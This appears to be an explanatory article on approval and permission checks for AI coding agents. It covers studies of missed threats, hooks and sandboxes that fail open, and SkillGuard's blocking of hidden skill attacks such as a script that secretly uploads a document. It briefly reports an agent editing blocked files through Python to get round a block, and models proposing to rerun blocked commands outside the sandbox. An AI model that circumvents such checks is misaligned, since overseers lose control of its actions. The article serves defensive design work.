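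When another program runs Claude Code through the Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for building agents, Claude Code by default refuses calls that are not already approved unless a hook or the calling program approves them, according to Anthropic's documentation. The November setting, `denyInsteadOfPrompting`, also covers ordinary sessions in a terminal, a code editor or the desktop app, where a developer may have started a long task and left. If auto mode is also on, calls that its classifier approves still run.

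Anthropic's *settings reference* lists several side effects. Claude Code removes the tool the model uses to ask the user questions, so the model has to guess or stop when an instruction is unclear. A session in plan mode, where the agent only reads and plans, can't leave that mode by itself. In auto mode, the turn ends after 20 blocked calls in a row, which keeps the agent from retrying indefinitely.

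Two dialogs can still pause the session, one for confirming that the user trusts the project folder and one for choosing whether to use external tool servers that the project configures. A developer has to answer both before leaving.

Li's trials showed that Continue does the opposite. This never stalls a job, but the user must rely on outside protection, such as a container. The default is unlikely to change now that Continue is archived.

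### Threats that people approve

In a browser game by Alex Wauters, the player approves or refuses an agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about one threat in three:

| Kind of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
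| Lasting changes to the system | adding a scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running foreign code | installing a package with a deceptive name | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task | reading a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players did best on commands that simple rules also catch, such as those that delete critical folders, which Zed has built-in rules against. They did worst on access to credentials, which a technical limit can block without anyone having to judge the request. For example, Claude Code has a setting that stops its file tools from reading outside the working folders. With the sandbox on, the same setting also keeps shell commands out of most of the home folder.

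Three threats in the game ran a project script under an ordinary name, such as `analyze`. Players approved these 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out. The log just above the prompt showed what the script did, but many players evidently didn't read it or didn't understand it.

Players also refused a lot of harmless commands. They blocked the routine deletion of a build folder 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% caught every threat and refused at most one in five safe commands.

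The right answer to some requests depends on the user. Players split almost evenly over a command that displays the user's shell settings file. The command reveals secrets to the agent if the developer keeps access keys in that file, and is harmless otherwise.

About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. In real work, a developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears. In Anthropic's study, each tester was shown only one dangerous command, and most missed it. The studies differ in other ways, and time pressure in the game probably caused some mistakes, but the game's miss rate of one in three is more likely too low than too high for everyday use.

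Even that rate would give an attacker good odds. If each attempt has a one in three chance of approval, at least one of three attempts succeeds about 70% of the time. (This assumes that a user who refuses the first attempt doesn't become more suspicious of the next.)

Within a session, players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end. Fatigue or a rush to score points before time ran out could explain this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend in code review. Among people who reviewed code from more than one agent, approval rates for each of three agents rose by about nine percentage points over time. Better code could explain some of the rise, and reviewing finished code differs from judging a command before it runs.

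### What developers report about their own approvals

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed users of coding agents in August and September, recruiting them through social media, referrals and Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. Most of the rejected submissions had been completed too quickly, and others were incomplete, duplicated or apparently written by bots.

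The survey asked how often respondents approved seven types of agent action without close review. For a single type, the share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or other outside services. Most respondents did this for at least one type:

| Respondents | Often approved at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| All 203 | 64% |
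| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 61% |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 67% |
| Knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents | 70% |
| Knew of none | 43% |

The gap between careful code reviewers and the rest is small enough to be due to chance. Code review comes too late for some of these actions anyway, since a command that reads a password file may leave no trace in the finished code. Only 20% of respondents kept or checked a log of what their agents did.

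Respondents who knew of security problems were less careful, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that knowing about risks makes people careless, because the survey didn't measure how many requests each person received, and people who receive many may both approve faster and hear about more problems. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that warning developers about incidents will make them more careful.

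Respondents who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types without careful review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a preview of an action's effects would help in the same way, but they haven't tested this.

Respondents described their own habits, and the researchers didn't observe any approvals. Approving a familiar command without close review can also be reasonable. The survey had no question about allow rules, so two respondents who gave the same answer may have been seeing very different requests.

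### Asking less without allowing more

A strict permission check can fail to protect users if it interrupts them so often that they turn it off. The earlier estimate for Codex's rules was two or three interruptions per prompt, so a developer who sends 20 prompts a day would face 40 to 60 approval requests, nearly all harmless. A developer who turns approvals off would also miss the rare request that matters, so a looser check that users leave on may protect them better than a strict one they disable.

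This is a good argument against requesting approval for everything, but a check can be strict without prompting the user. It can apply a narrow approval saved earlier, confine the command, or refuse it and let the model try something else. Some products, such as Claude Code in auto mode, now let a second model answer approval requests.

A permanent approval safely reduces later requests only if its rule covers little beyond the command the user saw. Docker's rules can specify both the command and the folder it runs in, but Docker's example of a safe shell agent allows every use of `find`, which can delete files as well as search for them. According to the August audit, Codex doesn't suggest permanent rules for lines it can't parse with confidence, or for interpreters and programs that run package scripts. Goose, another agent in the audit, applies each permanent approval to a whole tool,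 whatever its arguments.

Approvals that last for one session need the same care. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that controls skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. If a user approves an action for the session, SkillGuard keeps the limits of the original rule, such as a restriction to the workspace.

A sandbox can remove the need for many approval requests, but it also prevents agents from completing some tasks. Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without prompting, though deny rules and ask rules for particular commands still apply. Sandbox users had this behavior by default until version 2.1.324 and now have to turn it on. By default, the model can also propose rerunning a blocked command outside the sandbox, which may bring back the request the sandbox was meant to avoid. Anthropic provides a setting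 that forbids these reruns.

A refusal causes the user little trouble if the model is told what it can do instead. When Claude Code blocks a read outside the working folders, the error message instructs the model to ask the user to add the folder. Each SkillGuard rule can include a fallback message. Auto mode is less helpful. In most sessions, the model receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", according to the September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

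A model that gets no explanation may try another way to get the same result, as Bell Main's agent did when it edited blocked files through Python. An explanation doesn't rule this out, but it gives the model a legitimate alternative.

### When a supporting check fails

Permission checks rely on hooks, classifiers, sandboxes and other components that can crash, time out or return an unreadable answer. The failure of a component that approves actions must not count as approval, and the failure of one that blocks actions must block the action, because otherwise an attacker could remove the protection by making the component crash.

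SkillGuard follows this rule for shell commands. After the ordinary permission check, a second model infers what the command and any scripts it refers to would need, such as network access. SkillGuard blocks the command if this analysis fails, if a deny rule applies or if the user refuses. In one example, an altered document-editing skill includes an instruction to run a backup script that secretly uploads the document. SkillGuard blocks the script because it needs a network permission that the skill never declared. Players of Wauters's game often approved scripts of this kind.

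Failing closed doesn't help when the analysis finishes and the harmful action uses only permissions that the analysis allows. Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard with small models in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, using 50 skills with hidden attacks. With SkillGuard, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 35.3% to 20.7% when the attack blended into the task, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when it was blunt. With the blended attacks, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 97.6% to 78.0% in Codex but didn't change in Claude Code or Gemini CLI.

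No real users took part in the SkillGuard tests. The test program approved every permission that a skill had declared and blocked the rest. Pan and colleagues consider the results a lower bound on SkillGuard's protection, because a person might refuse a suspicious request. However, their design also has SkillGuard ask the user about undeclared permissions, which the tests blocked. A hurried user could approve some of those, so the protection could also be weaker in practice.

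Claude Code's hooks can fail open, as they did in Bell Main's project. *Claude Code Hooks Explained* (2026) warns that exit code 1, the usual code for failure, blocks nothing. Anthropic says that if a hook finishes without reporting a decision, the call continues through the normal permission flow. In Manual mode, the user may then get a prompt, but if a broad allow rule matches, the call runs.

On November 3, Anthropic added `onFailure: "block"` for hooks that developers write as functions in Agent SDK programs. With this option, an error in the function blocks the action. One bug can therefore stop every call the hook covers, perhaps for a whole night, but the team will notice in the morning.

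If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for instance because a new build server lacks a program the sandbox needs, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit with an error instead. Teams that rely on the sandbox for unattended runs should turn this setting on, since nobody will be there to notice that the sandbox is missing.
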